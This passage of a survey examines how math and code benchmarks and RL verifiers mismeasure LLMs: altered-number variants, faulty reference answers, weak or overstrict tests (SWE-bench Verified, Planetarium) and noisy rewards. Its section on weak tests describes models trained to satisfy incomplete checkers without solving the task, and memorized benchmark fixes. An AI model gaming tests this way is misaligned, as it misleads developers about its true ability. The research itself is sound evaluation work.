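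The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved 32.57% of the problems, followed by o1-preview with 27.16% and GPT-4o with 26.93%. The November 2025 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues gives the same scores. All three models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

A UTMath score reflects both mathematical reasoning and programming skill. To find out how much the reasoning mattered, the researchers had other models write programs from GPT-4o's reasoning instead of their own, and their scores rose. Memory can also contribute to a score, because testing late terms catches a program that only stores the published terms, but not one that the model remembers from the database.

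### Changing the numbers in a question

*ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used programs to produce new questions instead. The researchers took 2,000 questions from GSM8K and 1,000 from MATH, and GPT-4o wrote a Python function for each. They kept a function only if it returned the dataset's answer when given the original numbers, which left 1,121 questions from GSM8K and 268 from MATH. GPT-4o then proposed new numbers and rewrote the questions to use them, and the functions computed the new answers.

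The models being tested could answer in prose. GPT-4o, given worked examples in the prompt, scored 93.73% on the original GSM8K questions and 75.68% on the altered ones. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 84.34% to 50.76%. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores on fixed questions overstate how well models reason.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, used a similar method with newer models and more checks on the altered questions. In one original question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The variant changes 48 to 30 and "half" to "a fifth", so the new total is 30 + 30/5 = 36. The variant has to keep the relationship between the months. If it gave her May sales as 5 clips, the right total would be 35, and the stored answer of 36 would be wrong.

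Only questions that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had originally answered correctly were eligible. Of 1,885 such questions from GSM8K, 732 produced a variant that passed all the checks. Gemma 4, an open Google model, answered 74.18% of these variants correctly, and GPT-OSS answered 87.84% correctly. Barker and colleagues report these results as drops of 25.82 and 12.16 percentage points from 100%.

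That starting point is fair only for GPT-OSS, and even it might miss some of the original questions on a second attempt. Gemma 4 probably got some of them wrong the first time. The table compares each model's score on all the original questions with its score on the variants, for GSM8K and for MAWPS, a collection of simpler word problems.

| Model | Questions | All originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
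| Gemma 4 (31B) | GSM8K | 81.35% | 74.18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GSM8K | 82.95% | 80.60% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | GSM8K | 94.25% | 87.84% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | MAWPS | 94.47% | 98.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | MAWPS | 88.43% | 96.62% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | MAWPS | 95.94% | 98.81% |

All three models did better on the MAWPS variants, but the new numbers are unlikely to be the reason. The variants come only from questions that GPT-OSS had solved and that the software could convert, and those are probably easier than average. The same selection affects the GSM8K rows, so the differences there do not measure the effect of new numbers either. Measuring that effect would require each model to answer the originals of the same 732 questions.

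### What else can lower the score

A model that has memorized an answer, or that uses a method like s*s that works only for the original numbers, will do worse when the numbers change. But a model with a sound method will also do worse if the new numbers are harder to calculate with, or if the new question or its stored answer is wrong.

#### Harder numbers and chance

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 100 GSM8K questions and produced 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models and found lower scores on the variants, which they took as evidence that the models did not truly reason.

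With only 100 original questions, chance alone can produce a drop of a few points. For a model that gets 90 of them right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20.

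They also found that the numbers in the variants tended to be larger than in the originals. Once they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When the models wrote Python functions and an interpreter did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop also disappeared. This suggests that phi-2 had mostly set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated.

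A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 questions are too few to detect a small drop. The 20 models are also small and old. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 percentage points on variants from the same benchmark when it reasoned in prose. Letting it run code did not make it more robust.

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) altered 100 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. In 63 of them, it changed the variable names and some wording but kept the numbers. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the variants. Harder numbers are a less likely explanation for this drop, since most of the variants kept the original ones. The researchers suspect memorization. However, the result combines those 63 problems with 37 in which the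 numbers also changed, so it does not show how much renaming alone mattered.

#### Faulty variants

A reference program can be wrong even if it returns the right answer to the original question. If GPT-4o had written s*s for the perimeter of a square of side 4, the function would have passed the filter Yu and colleagues used, because s*s and 4*s both equal 16 when s is 4. A model that gave the right perimeter for a different side would then have been marked wrong.

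Three people checked 100 cases from GSM8K and 100 from MATH, and found errors in 8 of the GSM8K cases and 17 of the MATH cases. Some errors came from faulty programs, and others from new numbers that made a quantity negative when it had to be positive.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much the errors lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. If 8% of the GSM8K variants have a wrong stored answer and GPT-4o was marked wrong on all of them, its accuracy on the rest was 75.68/0.92, or about 82%. The same calculation for MATH gives 50.76/0.83, or about 61%. Faulty variants would then explain about a third of each drop, leaving drops of 11 points on GSM8K and 23 on MATH.

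GPT-4o's mistakes were also concentrated in certain questions. On GSM8K questions it had originally solved, it got 79.52% of the variants right. If mistakes were spread evenly, it would get all five variants of a question right about 32% of the time (0.7952⁵), but it did so for 58.80% of questions. A wrong reference program would produce this pattern, because it can generate wrong answers for all five variants. A question that the model had first answered correctly by luck would also produce it.

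Formatting can also distort these comparisons. In the same experiment, GPT-4 Turbo got only 54.75% of the original GSM8K questions right, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, got 88.26%. Most likely, the software failed to find many of GPT-4 Turbo's answers in its responses.

Faulty variants can cause nearly all of a drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant facts to their questions, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Opus wrote new ones, and the drop was about as large as before. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the fact added to each question was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 questions passed. For example, a question about the total price of some items might mention that they cost €12 each last month,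 and a reader could reasonably wonder which price to use. On the 117 clear questions, the models lost at most 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed about many borderline cases, and the 117 questions may be easier than the ones Mirzadeh and colleagues used. Even so, the large drop seems to have come mainly from ambiguous questions.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

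A benchmark of general programs has a similar weakness, because its tests may accept wrong programs or reject right ones. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a fraction p of the problems. The tests accept a fraction a of its wrong programs and reject a fraction r of its right ones. The benchmark then reports

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If p is 50%, a is 20% and r is 10%, the score is 45% + 10% = 55%. This is close to the true figure of 50% because the two kinds of error partly cancel, but 10 of every 55 accepted programs are wrong.

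Nobody can read a from the test results, since a wrong program that passes looks like a right one. One way to estimate it is to add stronger tests and see which programs now fail. Yang and colleagues did this for eight models, by comparing the share of problems solved on the easy cases alone with the share solved on all cases. Five of the results are:

| Model | Easy cases only | All cases | Share of passes lost |
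|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.95% | 26.93% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.86% | 19.11% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 24.60% | 20.53% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.84% | 19.43% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.09% | 16.09% | 27% |

Between a sixth and a quarter of the programs that passed the easy cases failed a hard one. Some of them were probably correct but slow, so these figures overstate how many were wrong. But a program can also pass all the cases and still be wrong on an input that nobody tried.

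The hard cases also changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-Math and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the easy cases, but slightly behind both on the full set. Weak tests therefore raise some models' scores more than others.

### Tests that reject right programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model edits the project's code, for example to fix a bug, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 as a cleaner version of an earlier benchmark, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. It became one of the main measures of programming ability, but OpenAI has since stopped using it.

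OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular function names that the task description didn't mention, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features unrelated to the task.

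The audit covered problems that models tended to fail, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, already 16% of the 500. If the tests rejected every reasonable solution to those 82, a model could score at most 84% without knowing details that the task leaves out.

The audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce some of the original fixes exactly, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data. Flawed tests make this problem worse, because they favor a model that has memorized details of the original fix, such as the expected function name, over one that works out a correct solution.

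In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its tasks are longer and come from more varied projects. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit, which examined models' attempts and failures for signs of flawed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified still show that a model can produce code that passes the benchmark's tests. They are now a poor way to compare leading models, since a difference of a few points may arise because one model memorized more solutions or happened to guess more of the names the tests expect.

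### A benchmark with thousands of wrong questions

In the benchmark Planetarium, a model has to translate a planning problem from English into PDDL, a formal language for such problems, and software checks whether the result is equivalent to a reference version. The tests were sound, but half the questions in the floor-tile category, which involves robots on a grid of tiles, were wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues found that 3,086 of the 6,172 questions in that category did not match their references.

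Planetarium produces its English questions automatically, by inserting details from the reference into sentence templates. Two bugs in the templates affected all 3,086 questions:

- The sentence giving a robot's position contained the robot's own name where the tile should have been, as in "The robot is at tile robot1." The real position appeared nowhere in the question.
- Every sentence about neighbouring tiles stated the relationship backwards. If tile 2 was to the right of tile 1, the question put tile 1 to the right of tile 2.

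Vaccarino and colleagues noticed the problem because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so badly in this category. They read all the failed questions in a sample of 100 and found that the failures depended on which template produced the question. The table shows how many questions the two models got right before and after the researchers repaired the text.

| Floor-tile questions | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
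|---|---|---|
| 42 sound questions | 22 | 40 |
| 58 faulty questions, as published | 0 | 0 |
| The same 58, with only the robots' positions repaired | 4 | 4 |
| The same 58, with only the directions repaired | 6 | 5 |
| The same 58, with both repaired | 52 | 49 |

The software marked the models wrong for accurately translating faulty questions. Because of these faults, no model could have scored above 80.7% on the full sample of 300 planning problems. Sonnet scored 79.7%, one percentage point below that limit, and its score rose to 96% after the questions were repaired.

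Software wrote the questions and marked the answers, so nobody had to read the text. The floor-tile category also has no training questions, so nobody came across the errors while training a model. A category where every model scores exactly zero is a good place to look for such mistakes. Vaccarino and colleagues released a corrected version but kept the original questions for their main results so that others could compare those results with earlier work.

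### Reporting more than one score

A single score doesn't show which of these checks a model failed. A benchmark that asks for both a program and a final answer can report five separate figures. Here are invented results for two models on the same 1,000 problems.

| Measure | What it counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution success | Programs that run and return output of the required form | 960 | 880 |
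| Program-answer agreement | Programs whose output equals the model's reported answer | 940 | 800 |
| Answer accuracy | Reported answers that equal the reference answer | 800 | 740 |
| Tests passed | Programs that are right on every new input tried | 620 | 720 |
| Full success | Problems on which the model meets all four requirements | 600 | 660 |

Model A scores higher on the top three measures, and Model B on the other two. Of Model A's 800 right answers, 200 came with a program that failed some other check, compared with 80 of Model B's 740. Perhaps Model A often writes programs that hard-code the answer or work only for the original numbers. Model A would suit someone who needs an answer to one question, and Model B someone who wants to reuse the program.

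Full success needs its own count because it cannot be calculated from the other figures. Model B passed the tests on 720 problems and gave the right answer on 740, but these are not all the same problems. If a benchmark publishes the result of each check for each problem, readers can work out any combination they need.

The percentages should also use the same denominator. Model A passes the tests on 62% of all problems but on 65% of those where its program runs. Model B's figures are 72% and 82%. Counting only programs that run favours a model or language whose programs run less often, as with the MiniZinc programs described earlier.

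When an evaluation changes the numbers in its questions, a useful report gives each model's score on the original questions and their variants, and counts how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy when reasoning in prose fell by 1.3 points, but 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. About 0.5% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between attempts.

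An evaluation should also report the share of faulty questions beside the score. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which found a drop of about 10% for nearly all its models when only the values in GSM8K questions changed, shows this share on top of each bar in its charts. The top of the bar is the score a model would have if it had answered every faulty question correctly. If a model scores 80% and 8% of the variants are faulty, its score on a repaired benchmark could be as high as 88%, so faulty questions could account for up to 8 points of a 10-point drop from 90%.

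## Using executable checks in training

Developers can also use the checks that score benchmark answers to train a model. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked examples word by word, and running code can help developers produce those examples or discard bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the checks determine the reward for each of the model's own attempts.

Developers can inspect a fixed set of examples before training starts, but they cannot do this when training with rewards, because the model keeps producing new solutions that nobody has read.

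### Turning program runs into written reasoning

Jung and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, translate records of program runs into prose, then used the translations for supervised fine-tuning. The programs covered logic puzzles, mathematics, scientific computing and system modelling. Qwen3-32B had to write as if a person were tracing the code mentally, while keeping the recorded values. This produced about 15,000 examples.

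They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on these examples and compared it with versions trained on other texts from the same source. The comparison used the average of seven scores in coding, mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training text | Average | LiveBench mathematics | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 59.5 | 75.5 |
| Solution code | 47.2 | 33.1 | 69.7 |
| Untranslated execution records | 36.4 | 3.1 | 63.5 |
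| Reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote without a record | 56.9 | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| Translated execution records | 58.5 | 61.0 | 81.4 |

The untranslated records contain no mistakes about what the programs did, but training on them did the most damage. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the records' format, which is very different from ordinary written reasoning.

Training on the translated records raised the model's average score by 1.8 points. Nearly half of that gain came from BBH, where training on reasoning written without a record helped just as much. On average, the translated records beat that reasoning by 1.6 points, mostly on coding, science and LiveBench's reasoning questions. The model also wrote about 20% less than before training and hit the length limit 72 times instead of 123.

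In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that supervised training never checks the individual steps. It only makes the example's text more likely, so a wrong value for a variable may count no more than an unexpected word. They prefer to reward the model for getting the steps right.

### Rewarding the parts of a solution

Liu and Xie reward many parts of a mathematical solution at once. Each problem comes with a graph of subquestions that shows which results depend on which others. In the problem about common factors, for example, the graph has separate subquestions for even and odd n, and both lead to the probability. The graph also gives the name and inputs of each Python function the model has to write. The model receives the graph but not the tests.

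The reward has eight terms:

| Symbol | What earns the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| M | The required tags mark the parts of the response | 0.10 |
| S | The functions have the prescribed names and inputs | 0.15 |
| E | The functions run | 0.50 |
| U | The functions pass unit tests | 0.75 |
| P | The functions pass property tests | 0.50 |
| D | Results carry over between subquestions as the graph requires | 0.05 |
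| Y | The reported answer equals the reference answer | 1.50 |
| B | The program's output equals the reported answer | 0.75 |

M, Y and B are either 0 or 1, and the others can take values in between. Passing half the unit tests, for instance, earns half of 0.75. A response without valid tags earns nothing. For any other response,

reward = 0.10 + 0.15S + g(0.50E + 0.75U + 0.50P + 0.05D) + 1.50Y + 0.75B

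The factor g is 1 if the answer is right and 0.25 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer gets a quarter of the credit for running code, passing tests and connecting the results.

This guarantees that a right answer with valid tags always earns more than a wrong one. The four terms inside the brackets add up to at most 1.80. The best possible wrong answer has perfect functions and agrees with its own program, while the worst right answer earns only the rewards for tags and for the answer:

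- wrong answer, at most: 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 × 1.80 + 0.75 = 1.45
- right answer, at least: 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60

If g were always 1, a wrong answer could earn up to 2.80. If g were 0 for wrong answers, most of the credit for partial progress would disappear. The remaining quarter helps when every attempt at a problem fails, because training can still favour the attempts with better functions.

In the square example, 4*s and s*s both give the right answer for a side of 4, but the tests distinguish them. Suppose the hidden unit tests use sides of 5 and 10, and a property test checks that doubling the side doubles the output. D is 0 because there is only one function. The score is then 4.25 for 4*s and 3.00 for s*s, which fails both kinds of test.

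If two of four attempts use 4*s and the other two use s*s, the mean reward is 3.625 and the standard deviation is 0.625. GRPO then gives the 4*s attempts an advantage of +1 and the s*s attempts an advantage of −1. If the reward depended only on the final answer, all four advantages would be zero. But if one attempt uses s*s and the other three give wrong answers, the s*s attempt has the highest reward in the group, and training reinforces it despite the failed tests.

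Liu and Xie also score each function separately and compare it with the same function in the other attempts. This comparison determines how strongly training reinforces the function's text. The ordering of right and wrong answers does not apply to these scores, so a perfect function in a solution with a wrong answer can score 0.96, while a function that crashes in a solution with a right answer can score 0.90, leaving aside the small term for connections. This seems desirable because the perfect function is worth keeping.

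#### Results and missing comparisons

The researchers started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a 9-billion-parameter model, and used supervised training to teach it the format. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 866 problems, with four attempts at each. The table shows results on 400 other problems.

| Result | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 173 (43.25%) | 270 (67.50%) |
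| Full success | 129 (32.25%) | 209 (52.25%) |
| Right answer without full success | 44 (11.00%) | 61 (15.25%) |
| Share of right answers without full success | 25.4% | 22.6% |

Reinforcement learning produced many more solutions that passed every check, but it also produced more right answers, so the proportion of right answers that came with such a solution rose only slightly. The gap between the rates of right answers and full success grew from 11 to 15.25 percentage points.

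Not all of the 61 solutions in the gap contain flawed reasoning. Full success also requires valid tags, complete code blocks and the prescribed function names and inputs, so a mathematically sound solution with a misnamed function does not count as a full success.

Liu and Xie tested the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, without this training. It fell short on 11 of its 210 right answers (5%), but its code ran successfully on only 54.75% of the problems. The limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) per response may have cut off some of its longer solutions, so its right answers may have been mostly on easier problems.

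Liu and Xie then trained their model further on 60 hard problems, using GPT-5.6 Terra to diagnose failed attempts. This raised the number of correct answers from 270 to 276.

The main improvement is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test problems, but the experiment does not show what caused it. The experiment did not include a version trained with a reward for final answers alone, one without the reduced credit for wrong answers, or one without separate scores for each function. ReTool, described at the start, used a reward for final answers only and still gained 26 percentage points over its supervised stage, so much of the gain here might also have come without the hidden tests.

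### Predicting what a program does

Hidden tests require someone to work out what each function should return. Tang and colleagues avoid this by giving the model a finished program and asking what it does, because the interpreter can always supply the right answer. Take this short program:

```
total = 0
for x in [3, 1, 2]:
    if x > 1:
        total = total + x
```

The model has to predict that `total` ends up as 5. It also answers questions about the steps, such as which line runs after the comparison when `x` is 1, or what type and value a variable has at some point. The reward is

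reward = 2 × ((1 − α) × output + α × steps)

Here `output` is 1 if the predicted result is right and 0 otherwise, and `steps` is the fraction of questions about steps that the model answers correctly. With α set to 0.5, a model that predicts the right result and answers seven of ten questions correctly earns 1.7. If it predicts the wrong result but still answers seven correctly, it earns 0.7. Setting α to 0.25 or 0.75 gave similar performance. In other exercises, the model is given an output and has to find an input that produces it. Any input that works earns the full reward of 2.

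Tang and colleagues also used execution to choose the exercises. They had a language model write the programs, starting with simple ones and adding nested loops and conditions. They started with about 479,000 combinations of program and input and removed those that crashed, ran too long or produced very long outputs. Before training the model on the exercises, they had it predict each output ten times and dropped every exercise it got right more than three times, which left 119,358.

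They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The average in the table covers seven measures of how well a model can trace code.

| Training | Average | Output (CRUXEval) | Variable states | Order of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
| Rewards for outputs and inputs | 71.4 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 50.4 |
| Worked examples, then the same rewards | 76.3 | 83.5 | 67.2 | 51.4 |
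| Worked examples, then rewards for steps as well | 80.8 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.0 |

Most of the 20-point improvement came without any reward for steps. Adding that reward raised the average by 4.5 points, and about nine tenths of that gain came from the last two columns, which measure the skills the reward directly trains. Scores on the three tests of output prediction rose by only 0.9 to 2.1 points, and the score for finding inputs fell from 84.3 to 81.0.

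Training improved whichever skill was rewarded. Rewarding only answers about the next line led to scores of 74.7 for the order of lines and 68.8 for variable states. Rewarding only answers about variables led to scores of 54.6 and 75.7.

Learning to trace code also helped the model write code. Tang and colleagues continued training on programming problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. The average score on programming benchmarks was 53.9 when they started this stage from the original model, 54.9 when they started from the model trained without step rewards, and 57.1 when they started from the model trained with them. The step rewards therefore added about 2.2 points. The exercises had about ten lines of code each and used few outside libraries, so the effect on larger programs is unknown.

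These rewards do not test whether a program fits the question. If the program is s*s and the side is 5, the correct prediction of its output is 25, even if the question asked for the perimeter. A model that can make this prediction may be more likely to notice its own mistake, but the reward does not require it to.

### Separate rewards for answers and proofs

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to logic problems in which the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. For example, if Ana drinks exactly one of tea and coffee, and she drinks tea, then the statement "Ana drinks coffee" is false.

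Before answering, the model writes three passages that consider whether the statement is true, whether it is false, and whether the premises leave it open. If the model thinks the statement is true or false, it includes a Lean proof in the corresponding passage. It includes no proof for "unknown", because failing to prove a statement or its opposite does not show that no proof exists.

The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and the right format. Each passage also earns a reward of its own, based on three questions:

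- Is its verdict right?
- Does Lean accept its proof, if it needs one?
- Is its verdict consistent with its proof and with the final answer?

If the model correctly answers "false" about Ana but Lean rejects the proof, the answer still earns its full reward. The passage supporting "false" earns credit for its verdict, but none for the proof or for consistency. In Liu and Xie's method, by contrast, a wrong final answer reduces the credit for working functions.

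Chen and colleagues tested several versions on 1,700 questions from six collections. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions in ordinary language, no training | 80.70% |
| Questions with a Lean translation, no training | 90.00% |
| The same, trained with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Trained with rewards for answer and format | 92.70% |
| Trained with rewards for each passage as well | 93.67% |
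| The same, with up to three proof repairs during the test | 96.53% |

The Lean translation helped far more than any of the training. Training with random rewards produced most of the gain that came from rewarding answers and format. Adding rewards for each passage raised the score by another 0.97 percentage points. The standard error of a score near 93% on 1,700 questions is about 0.6 points, so chance may account for some of that increase.

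Random rewards have helped Qwen models before. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one possible explanation is that the Qwen models had memorized benchmark questions. A study of a new reward therefore needs a random-reward comparison like the one in *VeriLogic*.

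The clearest evidence for the separate rewards comes from tests that applied them to the wrong text. Accuracy fell to 90.76% when each passage's reward affected the entire response, to 86.86% when it affected a random stretch of text, and to 72.75% when the passages for "true" and "false" swapped rewards. All three results are worse than rewarding only the answer and format, so adding proof rewards can lower accuracy if they reinforce the wrong text. The results also lend some support to Liu and Xie's decision to score functions separately, although the tasks differ.

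The complete system scored 96.53%, 1.83 points higher than LogicReward, an earlier method that also uses a theorem prover to reward steps. But that score includes the repairs, in which the model revises its proofs using Lean's error messages. Without them, the new method scored 93.67%, lower than LogicReward's 94.70%.

Chen and colleagues also kept only questions with a Lean version that compiled, and for "true" and "false" questions they required an accepted proof of the right answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about questions that are hard to formalize.

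### Learning from unreliable verifiers

A reward can be wrong because the check makes a mistake, the stored answer is wrong, or the tests are too weak. These errors have very different effects on learning, even when they are equally common.

#### Random mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a verifier makes mistakes at random. Let TPR be the share of right solutions it accepts and FPR the share of wrong solutions it accepts. These are also the average rewards of right and wrong solutions, so the difference between the two averages is

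J = TPR − FPR

After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, σ, right solutions have an expected advantage that is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. If p is the probability that the model writes a wrong solution and η is the learning rate, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The other factors cannot be negative, so the model improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. The last factor is zero when p is 1, so a model that never writes a correct solution cannot start to learn.

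A model can keep learning even when most rewards go to wrong solutions. Suppose 10% of its solutions are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 9 right and 18 wrong ones. Two thirds of the rewards go to wrong solutions, but right solutions still become more common because J (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7) is positive.

Experiments with a small Qwen model on Python problems showed the predicted reversal when J became negative. In the theory, random mistakes slow learning without changing where it ends, but real training can stop before it gets there. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 14.6 to 16.0 with J at 0.3, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

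Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted unit-test results while training Qwen3 8B. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result for all attempts at a problem. This changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability q, the expected advantage is

(1 − q)A + q(−A) = (1 − 2q)A

where A is the advantage with correct results. At 20%, the expected advantage is 60% of its normal size, and at 40% it is only 20%.

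The results roughly followed this pattern. The average loss was at most 1 percentage point up to a reversal rate of 20%, about 2 points at 30%, and much larger at 40%. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the loss at a 20% reversal rate could be as large as 2.9 points.

Reversing the results of individual attempts lowered the best score more than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 for individual attempts and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 for correct results. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model, based on one training run each.

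#### Wrong reference answers

The random errors in these experiments change from one encounter with a problem to the next, but a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time. If the stored perimeter for a square with a side of 5 is 25, the matcher always rejects the correct answer, 20, and always accepts the result of s*s. J is negative on that question, even if the matcher works perfectly on all the others.

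Some earlier studies suggested that models could learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset from one of these studies that supposedly contained only wrong answers. They found that 16.4% of its entries were unsuitable, mostly because the answer was right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the software failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

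After those entries were removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest was 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than when trained with correct reference answers, depending on the benchmark. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random numbers as reference answers made the model worse than it was before training. When half of the reference answers were wrong, five improved training algorithms did not do noticeably better than ordinary GRPO.

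Natural errors had similar effects. In a sample of 600 training questions about translating English into database queries, 372 needed correction. Models trained on the original versions were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. For errors like these, repairing the data worked better than changing the algorithm.

#### Weak tests

Weak tests also accept the same wrong program every time it appears. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect on 250 simple Python problems. One group of models trained with the original tests, about three per problem, and the other trained instead with about 100 additional tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and the final evaluation used the larger test sets for both groups.

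The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems, models trained with those tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. The inflation was mainly a problem for anyone using the reward to judge the model's progress.

This may be because the models did not learn to make the mistakes that the weak tests missed. The share of rewards going to wrong programs stayed about the same throughout training, and the models were already writing the same kinds of wrong programs before training. Many of the apparent errors were also debatable. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong.

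Developers can find weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed only the original tests. This count predicted fairly well which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80).

Models can learn to satisfy incomplete tests without solving the task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by training models on long sums with decimal numbers. They added specific errors to an otherwise perfect checker and tracked both the rewards it gave and the models' true accuracy. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, and larger models or longer training may give different results.

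Random checker errors and consistent false rejections mostly delayed learning. Consistent false acceptances were more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, accuracy improved for a while and then levelled off. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned the reward, so there was little difference in reward to learn from. Some other false acceptances made accuracy collapse because they rewarded behaviour that interfered with doing the sums.

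The checker's overall error rate did not predict whether training would collapse or only stop improving. One checker that accepted wrong answers unevenly around the right one caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version made more errors but only stopped further improvement. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a much more accurate answer checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

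Whether a verifier has made an error depends on what the developer wants to reward. If the method matters, a verifier that accepts s*s as the perimeter of a square of side 4 makes a false acceptance every time, because the formula is wrong even though it gives the correct value, 16.
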